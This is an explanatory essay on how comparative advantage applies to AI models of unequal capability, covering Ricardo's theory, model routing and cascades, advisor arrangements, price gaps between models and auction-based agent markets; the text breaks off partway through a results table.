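# Comparative advantage and gains from trade among unequally capable AI systems

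## What comparative advantage says and what it assumes

Comparative advantage is an economic principle that explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Economists developed it to explain trade between countries, but Boudreaux points out in *Comparative Advantage* that it underlies all specialization and exchange, including exchange between two people on an island.

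AI systems differ widely in ability. A frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given time, may outperform a smaller model at every task a company has, and future systems may outperform people at every task. If the principle of comparative advantage holds in such cases, the stronger party still has a reason to trade with the weaker one. But the principle depends on conditions that fit countries better than software.

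A party has an absolute advantage in a good when it produces more of that good than another party from the same amount of time or resources. It has a comparative advantage when its opportunity cost, the amount of another good it gives up to produce one unit, is lower than the other party's, regardless of which party is more productive. One party can have an absolute advantage in every good, but when there are two goods it cannot have a comparative advantage in both, because the party that gives up less wine to make cloth must give up more cloth to make wine.

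The gains from trade are how much more the parties have after specializing and exchanging than they would have had alone. The terms of trade are the rate at which one good exchanges for another, and they determine how the parties divide those gains.

### Ricardo's England and Portugal

The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817, in the chapter on foreign trade in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He supposed that England needed the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needed 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal therefore had the absolute advantage in both goods, but Ricardo argued that it should still make wine and buy its cloth from England.

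Ruffin argues in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage* that Ricardo's four numbers are the labour behind the quantities the two countries actually exchange, rather than the labour behind one unit of each good, as readers often assume. On Ruffin's reading, each country's gain is the labour it saves by trading. England uses the labour of 100 men to make cloth and receives wine that it would have needed 120 to make, so it saves 20. Portugal uses 80 to make wine and receives cloth that it would have needed 90 to make, so it saves 10. The textbook reading leads to the same pattern of trade. A unit of cloth takes as much labour as 100/120 of a unit of wine in England, or about 0.83, and as much as 90/80 in Portugal, or about 1.13, so England has the comparative advantage in cloth.

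In this exchange England gives the product of 100 men's labour for the product of 80. Ricardo remarked that such a trade could not happen inside one country. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, capital would move to Yorkshire until the difference disappeared. If English capital and labour could move as easily to Portugal, he argued, it would benefit English capitalists and the consumers of both countries that "the wine and the cloth should both be made in Portugal". He thought capital and labour stayed at home because owners feared for capital outside their immediate control, and because people disliked leaving their country to live under a strange government and new laws. By Ruffin's count, 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of the principle deal with the immobility of capital and labour.

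In a footnote, Ricardo applied comparative advantage to two workers. One man is better than the other at making both shoes and hats, by a third for shoes but only a fifth for hats. Both men gain if the better worker makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. One AI model can likewise be better than another at two tasks but have a larger lead in one of them.

### Two models, proofs and reviews

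Suppose that in an hour a frontier model can write 10 mathematical proofs or review 100 pieces of software for mistakes, while a small model can write 1 proof or review 50 pieces of software. Different companies own the two models. Each company wants both proofs and reviews, and each has 10 hours of its model's time.

The frontier model has the absolute advantage in both tasks because it is ten times as fast at proofs and twice as fast at reviews. It gives up 10 reviews for each proof it writes, while the small model gives up 50. The frontier model therefore has the comparative advantage in proofs, and the small model has it in reviews.

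If the owners don't trade and each splits their model's time evenly between proofs and reviews, they get 55 proofs and 750 reviews in total. If the small model instead only reviews, while the frontier model spends 7 hours on proofs and 3 on reviews, the total rises to 70 proofs and 800 reviews, with no extra hours and no improvement in either model. The frontier model's owner then trades 10 proofs for 200 of the other owner's reviews.

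| | Frontier model's owner | Small model's owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, time split evenly | 50 proofs, 500 reviews | 5 proofs, 250 reviews | 55 proofs, 750 reviews |
| Specialized, before the exchange | 70 proofs, 300 reviews | 0 proofs, 500 reviews | 70 proofs, 800 reviews |
| After exchanging 10 proofs for 200 reviews | 60 proofs, 500 reviews | 10 proofs, 300 reviews | 70 proofs, 800 reviews |

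The frontier model's owner ends up with 10 more proofs and the same number of reviews. The small model's owner ends up with 5 more proofs and 50 more reviews.

The extra output comes from moving proofs to the model that gives up fewer reviews to write each one. When the small model spends an hour on reviews instead of proofs, it writes 1 fewer proof and does 50 more reviews. The frontier model can write that proof in six minutes, in which it would otherwise have done 10 reviews. Each proof moved therefore adds 40 reviews. Moving all 5 of the small model's proofs adds 200 reviews, and in the table the frontier model gives up 150 of those to write 15 more proofs.

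The exchange rate here was 20 reviews per proof, but any rate between 10 and 50 would benefit both owners. At a rate of *r* reviews per proof, the frontier model's owner gives up 10 reviews to produce a proof and receives *r* for it, gaining *r* − 10. The small model's owner gives *r* reviews for a proof that would have required giving up 50, gaining 50 − *r*. The two gains add up to 40 reviews per proof, so the rate only affects how the owners split that total. At 20 reviews per proof, the frontier model's owner gets 10 of the 40 and the small model's owner gets 30.

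John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, illustrated these limits with English cloth and German linen. Ten yards of cloth took as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England, and as much as 20 in Germany. If ten yards of cloth trade for 15 of linen, Germany gets all the gain from trade and England is no better off. At 20, England gets all of it. Mill argued that demand sets the rate between these limits, with better terms going to the party whose goods others want most and which wants little from them.

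Competition can push the rate to one limit. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) describes the modern version of the theory, in which a large country may still make both goods because its partner is too small to supply all it needs. World prices then equal the large country's own opportunity costs, and it neither gains nor loses from trade. The frontier model in the example is in the large country's position, since it still spends 3 hours on reviews. If many owners of such models competed, any rate above 10 would lead them to move their remaining review hours into proofs, and the extra proofs would bring the rate back down to 10. The owners of small models would then get the whole gain. Two owners bargaining alone could settle on any rate in the range.

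The same limits apply to the value of the models' time. Ruffin shows that the ratio of wages between two countries must lie between the stronger country's smallest and largest productivity leads. An hour of the frontier model is therefore worth between 2 and 10 hours of the small one, and at 20 reviews per proof it is worth 4. For longer lists of goods, Deardorff ranks them by the size of one country's lead and finds that the stronger country makes those in which its lead exceeds the ratio of wages. If the frontier model were three times as fast at translation, and its hour were worth 4 of the small model's, the small model should translate. The more hours the stronger party has, the less each one is worth relative to the other party's, and the more tasks it takes on.

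The gains from trade disappear if the two models have the same ratio of abilities. Suppose the small model could write 5 proofs or carry out 50 reviews in an hour. It would be half as fast as the frontier model at both tasks, and either model would give up 10 reviews to write a proof. Moving a proof from one model to the other would let the first do 10 more reviews and the second 10 fewer. The small model would still produce something useful, but trade would not increase the total output.

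The size of the gap in ability therefore matters less than how it varies across tasks, and progress can change that quickly. If the frontier model improved from 100 to 500 reviews an hour while its speed at proofs stayed the same, its owner would give up 50 reviews for each proof, the same number as the small model's owner, and would no longer have a reason to buy reviews. The likely result is absorption, in which one system takes over a task that it used to obtain from another. At 1,000 reviews an hour the roles would switch, and the small model would have the comparative advantage in proofs even though it writes them ten times more slowly. Ricardo saw that a modest improvement in English winemaking could end the trade with Portugal, and that a large one could lead the two countries to exchange occupations.

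### What the theorem takes for granted

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only under certain conditions. VoxEU's *Ricardo and comparative advantage 200* (2017) cites the economist Paul Krugman's view that people struggle with comparative advantage partly because it depends on many further assumptions that economists take for granted. Several of these assumptions matter a great deal for AI.

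The theorem assumes that each party's resources are fixed and that nobody can turn one party into the other. In Deardorff's model, each country has a fixed supply of labour that cannot cross the border. In the example, each owner has 10 hours of one particular model. If the small model's hours were hours on a computer that could run a second frontier model, its owner might do better to switch. This is replacement, in which the resources that run the weaker party go to more copies of the stronger one. It is the AI counterpart of moving English capital and labour to Portugal. A merger, in which two agents with separate goals or owners become one agent, also violates the theorem's assumptions, because one owner would then decide how to use all 20 hours and would have nobody to trade with.

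Ruffin notes that work by the economists Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones in the 1960s showed that Ricardo's insight can still hold when some resources move between countries, using a model where capital moves freely and labour does not. For AI, then, it matters whether the weaker party has anything that the stronger one cannot take over or copy.

Time must also be scarce. Saylor Academy's *Ricardian Model Assumptions* includes full employment, meaning that all available labour is in use. If the frontier model were idle for part of the day, its owner could use that time for reviews without giving up any proofs. The frontier model's opportunity cost of reviewing, which made the small model's reviews attractive, would then be zero.

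Each party must be free to refuse a trade and keep its outside option, which is what it gets without trading. The small model's owner can fall back on 5 proofs and 250 reviews, so it would refuse any deal that leaves it worse off. Comparative advantage gives the stronger party a reason to trade rather than do all the work itself, but no reason to pay for what it could take. If the frontier model's owner could seize the small model's 500 reviews without losing anything, it would finish with 70 proofs and 800 reviews, compared with 60 proofs and 500 reviews from trade. Taking another party's output or resources without payment is appropriation, and only something outside the theorem, such as law or the losses from a fight, can prevent it.

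In *Following in John Methuen's Early Eighteenth-Century Footsteps*, Watson (2015) argues that the trade in Ricardo's own example, which Ricardo presented as free, had already been set up to favour the English. Watson describes a background of gunboat diplomacy, competition for the slave trade and the forced appropriation of Brazilian gold that slaves had mined. This history doesn't change the arithmetic, but it suggests that two parties can have different opportunity costs, and trade on that basis, even when the weaker one has little freedom to decline.

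The transaction cost must be smaller than the gain from trade. This cost is the resources used to find a partner, specify the work, communicate, check the result and enforce the agreement. Each proof that the two owners exchange creates a gain worth 40 reviews, so trade stops once the transaction cost exceeds 40 reviews per proof. Mill made the same point about transport, which uses up the whole saving when two countries' relative costs differ only a little, so each country makes the good for itself. For a team of AI agents, part of the transaction cost is coordination overhead, meaning the extra tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), turns or messages that the team uses compared with one agent.

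The work must also be of the same quality whoever does it. Saylor Academy's version assumes that goods are identical across countries, so a review has to be equally useful from either model. If only half of the small model's reviews were good enough to use, it would produce 25 usable reviews an hour. The range of acceptable rates would shrink from 10–50 reviews per proof to 10–25, even before counting the effort of finding the bad reviews.

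Finally, the parties must be able to divide the work without changing what each part costs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical model of AI automation, considers jobs made up of consecutive steps, some done by a person and some by an AI. Even when the person is cheaper at one step, after allowing for the AI's failures, it can be cheapest overall to leave that step to the AI, because this joins the steps around it into one unbroken run and saves the cost of checking in between. With suitable neighbouring steps, this holds however large the person's advantage is. (The paper calls that advantage comparative, although it compares only the direct costs of the step, not opportunity costs.) Proofs and reviews avoid this problem only because the example treats them as separate jobs.

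Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees little to the weaker party. It shows that a range of rates would benefit both sides, but not which rate they will settle on or whether the weaker party will earn enough to cover its running costs. Suppose that running the small model for 10 hours costs as much as 600 reviews sell for, and that the model can complete only 500 reviews in that time. Its owner does better by trading than by having the model work alone, but still loses money and should switch the model off.

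The same gap is more serious for people. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines artificial general intelligence as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks. It grants that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, but argues that their wages could still be too low to buy enough food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares human workers with horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

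## Strong and weak models sharing one pool of hardware

The two models in the example of proofs and reviews had different owners. Often, one company runs both a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one, and pays for all the compute (computing power, measured for instance in chip-hours) that they use. The company doesn't have to bargain with another owner over how to split the gains. It only has to decide which model does which work and whether to run both.

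If each model has its own fixed hardware, comparative advantage determines which model does which task, as it did for two owners. But much AI hardware can run either model, and then running the weak model is worthwhile only if its work is worth more than what the strong model could do with the same hardware.

### Ways to divide the work

In routing, the operator picks a model for each request before any model has worked on it. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the expensive model takes over only if that answer seems unreliable. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also describes cascade routing, which chooses the best model at each step and can skip or reorder models.

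Two early systems shaped this work. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in 2024, combined a router with a function that scores answer quality. It cut costs by up to 98%, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). RouteLLM, by Isaac Ong and colleagues, used data on people's preferred answers to train a router that chose between GPT-4 and a cheaper model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that RouteLLM's savings varied a lot with the type of question. It cut costs 3.66-fold on MT Bench, a test of conversation, while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score, but only 1.49-fold on school mathematics problems, where it kept 87% of GPT-4's score.

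Both systems chose a model for a single question. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps with tools such as web search. A long task may be mostly routine with a few difficult decisions, so it can make sense to use both a strong and a weak model on it. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes two ways to do this with its Claude models. In the advisor arrangement, a cheap model does the task from start to finish and calls a stronger one for guidance when it gets stuck. The stronger model reads the work so far and returns a plan or a correction, but never acts itself. In the orchestrator arrangement, the strong model divides the task among cheaper models.

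### The assignment rule

In all these arrangements, the operator should use the strong model only when its gain in value exceeds the extra compute it uses times what that compute would earn elsewhere. If *v* is the expected value of a model's work on a task and *c* is the compute it uses, the condition is

*v*(strong) − *v*(weak) > *λ* × [*c*(strong) − *c*(weak)]

where *λ* is the value of one unit of compute in its best other use. Economists call this a shadow price, because it measures what a scarce resource is worth to its owner even if nobody sells it.

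Suppose an operator has 110 units of compute, ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, and every success is worth the same. The strong model uses 10 units per task and succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. The weak model uses 1 unit per task and succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones.

| Assignment | Compute used | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model does everything | 20 | 11 |
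| Strong model does easy tasks, weak model does hard ones | 110 | 11.5 |
| Strong model does hard tasks, weak model does easy ones | 110 | 17 |
| Strong model does everything | 200 (over budget) | 17.5 |

The strong model is better at both kinds of task, but its extra compute adds much less on easy tasks than on hard ones. Using it instead of the weak model takes 9 more units of compute per task. This adds 0.05 expected successes on an easy task, or about 0.006 per extra unit, and 0.6 on a hard task, or about 0.067 per extra unit.

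If *λ* is between those two figures, the strong model should do only the hard tasks. If the operator had other work that earned 0.1 successes per unit, the 9 units would earn 0.9 successes there, and even the hard tasks should go to the weak model. If the compute would otherwise sit idle, *λ* is zero and the strong model should do everything.

The rule depends on the difference between the two success rates, while comparative advantage depends on ratios. Suppose the strong model succeeded at some very hard tasks 5% of the time and the weak model 1%. The strong model's fivefold lead would be larger than its fourfold lead on the hard tasks, but 9 units of compute would add only 0.04 successes. When the number of tasks is limited and each gets one attempt, a large ratio between two tiny success rates is worth very little.

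In practice, the operator doesn't know in advance which tasks the weak model will get right. A cascade avoids some of this guesswork. Suppose the operator could check every answer perfectly without using any hardware. The weak model would attempt all 20 tasks, using 20 units, and on average it would fail at one easy task and eight hard ones. Passing those nine to the strong model would take another 90 units. The cascade would use 110 units on average, compared with 200 for the strong model alone, and would succeed at least as often.

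Trying the weak model first would save far more on easy tasks than on hard ones. An easy task would take 2 units on average instead of the strong model's 10, but a hard task would take 9, because the weak model would usually fail and the strong model would then have to run too. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* raises the same objection to cascades in general.

In practice, checks are sometimes wrong. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring an answer's reliability. He first derived a version of the assignment rule for cascades. At the best settings, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of extra cost is the same at every point where a question can move up to a stronger model. If one point offered more accuracy for the money, the operator could raise accuracy at no extra cost by sending more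 questions up there and fewer elsewhere.

For the same budget, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest. Bouchard's simulations suggest that this is because a low score often means a question is hard for every model, so the cascade spends more of its budget on stronger models that also get it wrong. When he simulated accurate scores that reflected only the current model's mistakes, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks.

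Before the weak model writes anything, an operator can also estimate how likely it is to answer correctly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) made this estimate from the model's internal activity and sent the question to a stronger model if the weak one seemed likely to fail. This matched the stronger model's accuracy of 91.2% at 17% lower cost, a much smaller saving than FrugalGPT's best case.

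### Switching models during a task

For agents, the operator has to apply the rule repeatedly as a task unfolds. In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model does most of the work, and a large one steps in when progress stops. The large model plans briefly at the start, and then the small model takes over. At every step, the small model writes a brief explanation and a true-or-false judgement of whether the latest work has brought the task closer to its goal. If the judgement is false, the large model takes control for a limited number of steps. The limit is two steps plus two more for each consecutive judgement of no progress, up to a maximum. The small model resumes when the large one makes progress or reaches the limit. The system needs no separate router or extra training.

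Gao and colleagues tested this in two agent systems, DDV2 and WebSailor. The small models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The large ones had 38 billion in DDV2 and 32 billion in WebSailor. HLE-math is the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. BrowseComp-ZH tests research on the Chinese-language web.

| Test and agent system | Small model | AgentCollab | Large model | AgentCollab's speed relative to large model |
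|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-math, DDV2 | 8.0% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 2.31× |
| BrowseComp-ZH, DDV2 | 18.3% | 33.9% | 34.6% | 1.36× |
| HLE-math, WebSailor | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% | 1.29× |
| BrowseComp-ZH, WebSailor | 14.2% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.50× |

On HLE-math in DDV2, AgentCollab reached 21.1% accuracy, compared with 8.0% for the small model alone. This closed about 86% of the accuracy gap between the small and large models. AgentCollab ran 2.31 times as fast as the large model, and the small model alone ran 3.38 times as fast. Gao and colleagues also adapted RouteLLM and FrugalGPT to choose a model at each step. These versions reached 15.2% and 18.2% accuracy, and both were slower than AgentCollab.

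All these scores are low by current standards. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic's most capable generally available model scores 74.2% on the full exam with tools. The speeds measure time rather than compute, so they don't directly show how many chip-hours an operator would save.

The weak model has to be good enough to be worth helping. In WebSailor, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 9.7% on BrowseComp-ZH alone and 12.8% with help from the 32-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.2% without help. The pairing of the 3-billion and 32-billion models had the largest gap but gained only 3.1 points, even though Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration works better when the gap between the models is larger.

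AgentCollab relies on the small model to detect when it is stuck. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, doubted that models do this well and built a separate controller, ARIA, to choose when to consult an advisor. ARIA sorts task states into 24 categories based on progress, whether errors have appeared and whether the advisor has already helped. It learns from completed tasks which categories justify a consultation. Training applies the assignment rule by counting each success as 1 and subtracting a fixed penalty for each consultation.

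The weak model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the advisor. On 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the weak model alone solved 18% for $11.48 and the strong model alone solved 62% for $45.90. With ARIA, the pair solved 48% for $22.09. On customer service tasks, ARIA reached 93.3%, compared with 98.3% for the strong model, at about a third of the cost. It did less well on a varied set of command-line tasks, where it closed only 44% of the gap between the two models.

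Timing accounted for much of the gain. On SWE-bench, nearly the same number of consultations at random moments led to a success rate of only 28%. RouteLLM, which chooses one model for each whole task, solved 30% and cost $25.03. Assigning tasks to the strong model at random would have solved about 35% for the same money. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the price of a consultation, ARIA's consultations fell from 2.78 to 1.55 per task, and its success rate fell from 48% to 29.3%.

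When the agent system's own model decided when to ask for help, it asked only 0.41 times per task, mostly late, and the pair solved 29.3% of tasks. This seems to conflict with AgentCollab's good results from self-assessment. The difference may be that AgentCollab requires a judgement at every step and acts on it automatically, so the small model can't carry on without asking. When Gao and colleagues required a judgement only every five steps, accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 33.9% to 31.8% in DDV2 and from 22.5% to 19.4% in WebSailor. WebSailor's small model more often mistook a lack of progress for progress.

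The weak model also has to use the help it gets. In 58% of the SWE-bench tasks that still failed with ARIA, the main problem was that the weak model received relevant advice but did not act on it.

Anthropic's own tests also favour combining models, although Anthropic sells these arrangements and so has an interest in good results. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reported figures for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's top model, and the cheaper Sonnet 5. When Sonnet did the work and Fable advised about once per task, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's performance on a coding test at 63% of the cost. When Fable orchestrated Sonnet workers, the team reached 96% of Fable's performance on a web research test at 46% of the cost.

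*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trained an advisor on the past failures of the agent it was to help. On FrontierFinance, a benchmark of financial questions, the advised agent scored 56.6% at $1.14 per question, slightly above the frontier model Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 55.9% at $6.89. Without the advice, the agent scored 52.9% at $0.93, so the advice explains its higher score but not its lower cost. The agent also used its developer's proprietary software, while Fable ran in an open-source system.

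### When the hardware can run either model

These results show that a mixture of models can beat either one alone, but they don't guarantee that the weak model is worth running. In the earlier example, the frontier model can write 10 proofs or do 100 reviews in an hour, and the small model can write 1 proof or do 50 reviews. Suppose one operator owns both models and has hardware that can run either. The frontier model needs *k* times as much hardware as the small one.

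One unit of hardware here is the amount that runs the small model for an hour, producing 1 proof or 50 reviews. The frontier model needs *k* units for an hour's work, so it produces 10/*k* proofs or 100/*k* reviews per unit. The small model is the better choice for reviews only if *k* is above 2 (50 > 100/*k*), and the frontier model is the better choice for proofs only if *k* is below 10 (10/*k* > 1).

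| | Proofs per unit of hardware | Reviews per unit of hardware | What the operator should run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 50 | |
| Frontier model, *k* = 1.5 | 6.7 | 66.7 | Frontier model for both tasks |
| Frontier model, *k* = 5 | 2 | 20 | Frontier model for proofs, small model for reviews |
| Frontier model, *k* = 20 | 0.5 | 5 | Small model for both tasks |

At *k* = 1.5, the small model still has the comparative advantage in reviews, because neither model's opportunity costs have changed. But 10 hours on the small model's hardware would produce 500 reviews if it ran the small model, or 667 if it ran the frontier model. So the operator should replace the small model, much as Ricardo thought English capitalists would make their cloth in Portugal if they could move there.

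When the models share one pool of hardware, each task goes to the model that uses less hardware for it. Comparative advantage still predicts that the small model will do the reviews if the operator keeps both models, but it doesn't show that the operator should keep both.

The limits of 2 and 10 are the same ones that Ruffin's rule set for the relative value of the two models' time, because *k* now takes the place of the wage ratio. A weaker country's wages can fall until it is competitive at something, which keeps the ratio within the limits. A model's hardware needs don't fall when it loses work, so *k* can lie outside the limits. For a longer list of tasks, the frontier model should do those where its lead is greater than *k*. If its lead is greater than *k* on every task or on none, one of the models has no work.

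Lower-quality reviews make the operator more likely to replace the small model. If half of its reviews were unusable, the operator should keep the model only if *k* were above 4. Communication overhead between the models raises this threshold further.

The weak model can also replace the strong one. In the example with 110 units of compute, the weak model produces more successes per unit on both easy tasks (0.9 against 0.095) and hard ones (0.2 against 0.08). The strong model is useful only because the number of tasks is limited and each gets one attempt. Ten attempts by the weak model at a hard task use the same compute as one by the strong model. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong model. However, the operator would need a reliable way to recognize the successful attempt, and repeated attempts by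 one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

### How wide the cost gap is now

Outsiders rarely know how much hardware a commercial model needs. The model's price is the nearest public substitute for *k*, although prices include the developer's profit margin and models differ in how many tokens they use for the same work.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's smallest current model at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and at five times those prices for longer ones. Anthropic's *Pricing* covers the two models in between.

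| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Multiple of Haiku's price, short prompts | Multiple of Haiku's price, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 80 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 40 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 (short), $0.50 / $2.50 (long) | 1 | 1 |

If *k* were 80, the small model in the example would take over the proofs as well as the reviews. A gap this wide leaves a large model with the tasks that a small one almost always fails and those where a failure has serious consequences.

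The price gap can also change quickly. The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5, differed in price by only a factor of 10. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* notes that an operator must reset a router's cut-off whenever the price gap changes, even if the models' abilities stay the same. A router set for the old prices would now send too much work to the larger model.

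Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compared those earlier versions in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*. Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index at the highest effort setting, and Haiku 4.5 scored 17. The average task on the index cost $0.21 with Haiku 4.5 and, even at low effort, $2.37 with Fable 5.1. These averages are the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks, so they account for how many tokens each model uses (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

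Two strong models can also differ widely in cost. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. When overall scores are this close, the more expensive model is worth using only for tasks where it has a clear lead.

Among Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 varies widely by task. Fable scores 89.3% to Opus's 87.2% on a test of operating a computer, but 41.3% to 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Fable costs twice as much per token. If the two used similar numbers of tokens, an operator with many tasks of both kinds should use Fable for the freelance projects first.

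An operator can also make a strong model cheaper by running it at lower effort, so that it reasons for less time before answering. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored about 53% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools at low effort, for about $0.30 per question, and about 61% at the highest effort, for about $2.23. Martin advises developers to test stronger models at low effort, because they can cost less than a weaker model at high effort. An operator considering a small model therefore has to compare it with the large one at every effort setting.

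Switching between models adds a cost because a model must process all the text in a task so far before it can continue. Anthropic caches the result, which lets Fable 5.2 reread text for $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, but Martin notes that each cache works for only one model. If a task has reached 200,000 tokens, rereading them from Fable's cache would cost 4 cents, while processing them from scratch with Haiku 5.5 would cost 10 cents. Handing Haiku a single step would save money only if that step produced more than about 1,600 tokens of new text.

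Asking for advice on such a task is also expensive. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor reads the whole transcript and typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including its reasoning. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading the transcript for the first time would cost $1.60, and the advice would cost about 6 cents.

So far the hardware has been uniform, but many operators have a mixture of chips. *Should GPUs make Free Trade Agreements?* (Dborin, 2025) applies comparative advantage to the chips themselves. A language model first processes the prompt, which mostly requires fast calculation, and then writes the answer, which mostly requires moving data quickly from memory. A newer chip may be better at both but have a smaller lead in moving data. Dborin suggests using newer chips to process prompts and older ones to write answers, which would increase total output but slow each reply.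 He offers this as an intuition and had not yet tested it.

Ricardo's argument applies more directly to old and new chips than to strong and weak models, because an operator can load a different model onto a chip but can't turn an old chip into a new one. If electricity or space in the data centre runs short, though, the operator has a reason to replace old chips too, because new ones could make better use of whichever is scarce.

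## A market of specialist agents and one generalist

In the systems described so far, an operator or a controller assigns work to models and has to estimate how good each model is at each task. A market might produce a good division of labour without such estimates. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people coordinate by using knowledge that no central authority could collect. In the 1990s, Eric Baum applied this idea to AI in his Hayek machine, a collection of simple rules that each paired a situation with an action. The rules competed for the right to act, paid one another and gained or lost wealth.

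Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced Baum's rules with agents built on language models. In their best runs, a market of agents that could each do only part of a task outperformed a single agent that could do all of it. They also added an unrestricted generalist to one market, and it did not take over. However, all the agents in a market ran on the same model, so these results provide less evidence than they seem to about how weaker specialists would fare in trade with a stronger generalist.

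### How the agents pay each other

The agents in a market differ in their prompts, bids and wealth, and often in their tools. Part of each agent's prompt describes when it should act, and the rest describes what it should do. At each step of a task, the system asks every agent whether it should act on the work so far. The highest bidder among those that answer yes wins the auction and takes the next step.

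The winner pays its bid to the agent that won the previous step and keeps any reward that the task gives it. If *b* is the winner's bid and *r* is the reward, wealth *W* changes as follows:

*W*(winner) → *W*(winner) − *b* + *r*

*W*(previous winner) → *W*(previous winner) + *b*

The first winner pays the system, since no agent acted before it. When the reward comes only at the end of a task, it goes to the last agent. An earlier agent profits only if it leaves the work in a state for which the next agent pays more than the earlier agent paid.

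Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor that carries out the plan bids 5, and an agent that writes the final answer bids 8. A correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change in wealth if the answer is correct | Change if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the executor | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the answer agent | +3 | +3 |
| Answer agent | 8 to the executor | 10 or 0 from the task | +2 | −8 |

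A single failure costs only the answer agent money, but repeated failures also cause losses for agents earlier in the chain. If the executor's work is so poor that only half of the answers are correct, the last step is worth 5 on average. An answer agent that bids 8 then loses an average of 3 per task. With a starting wealth of 20 and a rent of 1 per task, it would run out of money after about five tasks. Only answer agents that bid less than 5 can survive, so the executor, which pays 5 for its own step, receives less than it pays and eventually runs out of money too.

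The rent also removes agents that never win, because every agent pays it at intervals and the system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero. A language model writes prompts for new agents by making small changes to a rich agent's prompt (mutation) or by correcting a failed agent's prompt. A newcomer bids slightly above the highest competing bid at the first step where it could act, so it always gets at least one chance. After that its bid never changes. Qi and colleagues also tried bids that rose with wealth and bids chosen by the language model, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

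Bids still rise over time, because newcomers outbid profitable agents. In the example, a new executor might enter at 5.1 and make 2.9 per task, while the old one would earn nothing and still owe rent. Further newcomers would push the executors' bids towards 8, passing their profit to the planner. Qi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up between *V* − *ε* and *V*, where *V* is what acting is worth to the best available agent and *ε* is the most that a newcomer can add to the highest competing bid. Agents in a mature market therefore keep little of what they earn, much as competing owners of frontier models would lose their gains from trade. The system uses agents' wealth mainly to decide which prompts to copy.

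The market also lacks the scarcity of agents' time that comparative advantage requires. An agent that wins one auction can still win the next, and the system can copy it. (In the science tasks, a rule does prevent the same role from acting twice in a row.) The auction therefore tends to give each step to the agent that is most valuable there, regardless of its lead at other steps. An agent that was best at everything could win every auction, whereas in Ricardo's example Portugal has too few workers to make all the wine and all the cloth.

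### Average runs and best runs

Qi and colleagues tested the market in five areas, including the four described here. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agents were planners, executors and verifiers (which check the work), and each could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. On Finance-Agent-Bench, a set of questions about company filings, each agent could use only one of four tools. FrontierScience-Research consists of open-ended scientific problems. In Cloudcast, the task is to write a program that sends data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible, so lower scores are better.

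| Test | Unrestricted single agent | Market, mean | Market, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
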